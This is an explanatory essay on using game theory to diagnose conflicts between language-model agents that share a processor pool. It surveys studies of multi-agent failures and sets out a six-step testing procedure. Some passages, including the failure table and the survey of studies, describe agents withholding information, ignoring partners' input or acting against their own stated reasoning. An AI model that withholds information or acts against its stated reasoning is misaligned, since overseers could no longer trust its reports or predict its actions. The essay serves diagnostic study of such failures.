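A grabbing type might respond in this way if it thinks a similar partner will make the same choice. Suppose it assigns this probability s, whichever action it takes. It then expects 4s from sharing and 2s + 5(1 − s) from grabbing, so it shares if s exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In the standard theory, the agent's choice is not evidence about its partner's, so a grabbing type always grabs. A developer who saw such an agent start sharing might wrongly conclude that it had been a sharing type all along.

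Some apparent effects of fear have simpler explanations. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly choose whether to attack, and the game ends when any agent attacks. Adding a third agent raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. But if every agent attacked independently with probability 0.2, adding a third would raise the chance of at least one attack from 36 to 49 per cent without changing how each agent behaved.

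None of these experiments isolates the effect of giving an agent credible information about its partner's goal. A developer could adapt the design of *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which tells the model exactly what rule its partner follows, then varies the rule and the payoffs across 500 scenarios for each game. The analyst knows what the model has been told about its partner's behaviour, so the model's preferences are easier to infer.

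### Turning a description into a formal game

A developer may have pages of instructions instead of a payoff table. *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) proposed that a language model could translate such text into formal games. *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024) applied the idea to agents in simulations. Trencsenyi has since developed the logic language used for hypergame rationalisation, in which such a translator can write down what each player misperceives.

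In this language, the payoffs for two sharing types in the pool would be:

- `payoff(share, share, 4, 4)`
- `payoff(share, grab, 0, 3)`
- `payoff(grab, share, 3, 0)`
- `payoff(grab, grab, 2, 2)`

The developer could translate each agent's account of the game separately and compare the results to find misperceptions.

The translator's mistakes would look exactly like misperceptions by the agents. If it wrote 5 instead of 3 in both places, it would turn two sharing types into two grabbing types and report an actual conflict. A syntax check would not catch this error. The developer should therefore ask the people who wrote each description which outcome they would most like, and translate several rewordings of it.

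### What studies of failures record

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goals fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. This is a useful first division, but it doesn't separate actual conflicts from mistaken ones. For example, two companies' schedulers have different goals, since each wants its own jobs done. Both goals may be achievable, but the schedulers may still fight because one misjudges the other.

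The best-known study of failures in groups of language-model agents, by Cemri and colleagues (2025), classifies the failures by what happened. It covers 1,642 records of agents working in seven software frameworks and lists 14 kinds of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises the study's three broad groups as system design, misalignment between agents, and task checking. *ToMAS* (2026) describes the misalignment group as failures to track or respond to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions.

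That sounds like a category of belief errors, but the individual labels fit other causes as well.

| What the record shows | It could be a belief error | It could be a goal clash |
|---|---|---|
| An agent withholds information | It thinks its partner already knows | It gains if its partner does not know |
| An agent ignores its partner's input | It thinks its partner is misinformed | Following the input would hurt its own goal |
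| An agent does not ask for clarification | It thinks it understood the request | Asking would delay its own task |

The same group also includes failures that need not involve other agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the scheme to its own agents, reports a rate of 32.3 per cent for misalignment between agents. Cases where an agent's action contradicts its own reasoning account for 13.2 points of this, and withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for only 2.7.

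*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer scheme that allows several labels for each failure, because several causes can interact. The scheme covers only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same problems occur without doing harm.

Juneja and colleagues come closer to a causal test. They accept a task only if the agents can complete it when all the private information is revealed to every agent. If agents then fail only when the information is private, the cause must lie in how they handle what each of them knows. The information-change test applies the same idea to a partner's goals. Half of Juneja and colleagues' tasks also give agents private objectives that do not directly conflict with the shared goal. Some agents announced their private objectives so early that their partners could block those objectives,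 which is a risk for any remedy based on sharing goals.

### Do goals and beliefs describe these agents?

The main argument for attributing goals and beliefs to a model is that doing so helps predict its behaviour. Llama's internal beliefs about its opponent were accurate enough that the best reply to them would have achieved 96 per cent of the possible improvement over its actual play. Sobotka and colleagues also found that their results on beliefs still held when they reworded the prompt or presented the games as realistic business situations. A model that cooperates once it has identified a cooperative opponent is easier to understand as an agent with beliefs than as a list of responses.

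The argument against applying the method to these agents is that they are often inconsistent in ways that no sensible set of goals and beliefs would explain. For example, a tendency to choose the option labeled "A" is neither a goal nor a belief about a partner. Models may also imitate how people write about a game. An agent that has read many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma could convincingly explain its partner's motives, regardless of what determines its own choice.

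Even a good prediction of an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent holds the beliefs used to make the prediction. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) compares agents' choices with those of an ideal player who estimates how likely others are to cooperate, but warns that the comparison doesn't show that the agents hold such an estimate. Sobotka and colleagues likewise note that what they call beliefs need not be beliefs in the philosophical sense.

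A developer can diagnose a clash without settling whether the agent really has beliefs, by comparing a belief-based explanation with a simpler one. If an agent grabs 90 per cent of the time, "it usually grabs" already predicts its behaviour well. The explanation that it fears its partner is worth adding only if the agent stops grabbing in the information-change test.

### A procedure for developers

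The experiments suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. Ask each principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, what it wants. Write the game down and run the three-condition test. Run it again with the goals in the agents' instructions, which may be different.
2. Copy each agent just before it chooses. Ask the copy what its partner will do, what its partner wants, and what its partner thinks the agent wants.
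3. Calculate the best reply to the stated beliefs and compare it with what the original agent does. Repeat this with different wordings and with the names of the actions swapped.
4. Run the information-change test, and include an irrelevant message as a control.
5. Compare the results to see whether a conflict exists, whether the agents believe it does, and whether their beliefs explain their actions.
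6. Choose a remedy and repeat the test.

The copy in step 2 keeps the questions from influencing the real choice. The questions can be short. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives the model the rules and the history so far, then asks it to predict the other players' average contribution as a single number. In the pool, the developer could ask for the probability that the other agent will share.

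Suppose agent A works for a film studio and agent B for a weather service. They share the processor pool, and last night both chose to grab. Each company needs only half the pool, and the operator charges any company that leaves another with nothing. Both companies therefore rank mutual sharing highest and have the sharing type's payoffs. The agents' instructions match these goals, so there is no actual conflict.

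The copy of A estimates a 40 per cent chance that B will share and states that B wants the whole pool. The copy of B estimates a 30 per cent chance that A will share and states that A wants to share but thinks B is a grabber. Both probabilities are below two thirds, so grabbing is the best reply for each agent and their actions follow from their stated beliefs.

The developer now runs each agent's decision 200 times under each of four conditions, swapping the names of the two actions in half of the runs. The swap changes the results by at most 6 percentage points, so the developer ignores differences up to that size.

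| What the agent learns before it chooses | A grabs | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 90% | 85% |
| An irrelevant message | 88% | 86% |
| Proof that the other agent wants to share | 20% | 82% |
| The other agent's final reservation for half the pool | 12% | 10% |

A mostly stops grabbing when it learns what B wants, so A was in a mistaken conflict. Telling B what A wants barely changes B's behavior, because B already knew. B stops only when it can see that A will share. B's fear was justified, because A believed B was a grabber and did grab. A's false belief about B therefore caused both agents to grab.

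The operator should verify both agents' goals and announce them to both in a shared message, so that each knows the other has seen it. Proving B's goal only to A is not enough. If B doesn't know that A has received the proof, B will still expect A to grab and will grab first, while A shares and gets nothing. If B still grabs after the shared message, the operator can make both agents' reservations for half the pool final at the same moment.

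Other results would call for other remedies:

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The principals' goals cannot be met together | Actual conflict | Bargain over which goals to give up |
| The principals' goals are compatible, but those in the instructions are not | Badly written instructions | Rewrite the instructions |
| The agent's action is not the best reply to its stated belief | The agent does not act on its belief, or its statement is inaccurate | Let it reason for longer, or have an ordinary program calculate the best reply |
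| The action changes when only the names of the options change | A habit | Change how the agent receives its options, then repeat the test |

Having a program calculate the best reply works only if the payoffs and beliefs it is given are right. Adding the belief to the prompt is less reliable. When Sobotka and colleagues tried this, it strongly affected the models' actions but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

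The procedure is harder to carry out when the agents have separate principals. The studio may not want the weather service to read its agent's instructions or run experiments on a copy of the agent. Each company can test its own agent and give the results to the operator, but the operator has to verify them, because a company whose agent is a grabbing type has a reason to hide it. Both companies also need to record which model and instructions they tested. If the studio replaces its model the following week, A may have different beliefs or a different habit, and the old diagnosis no longer applies.
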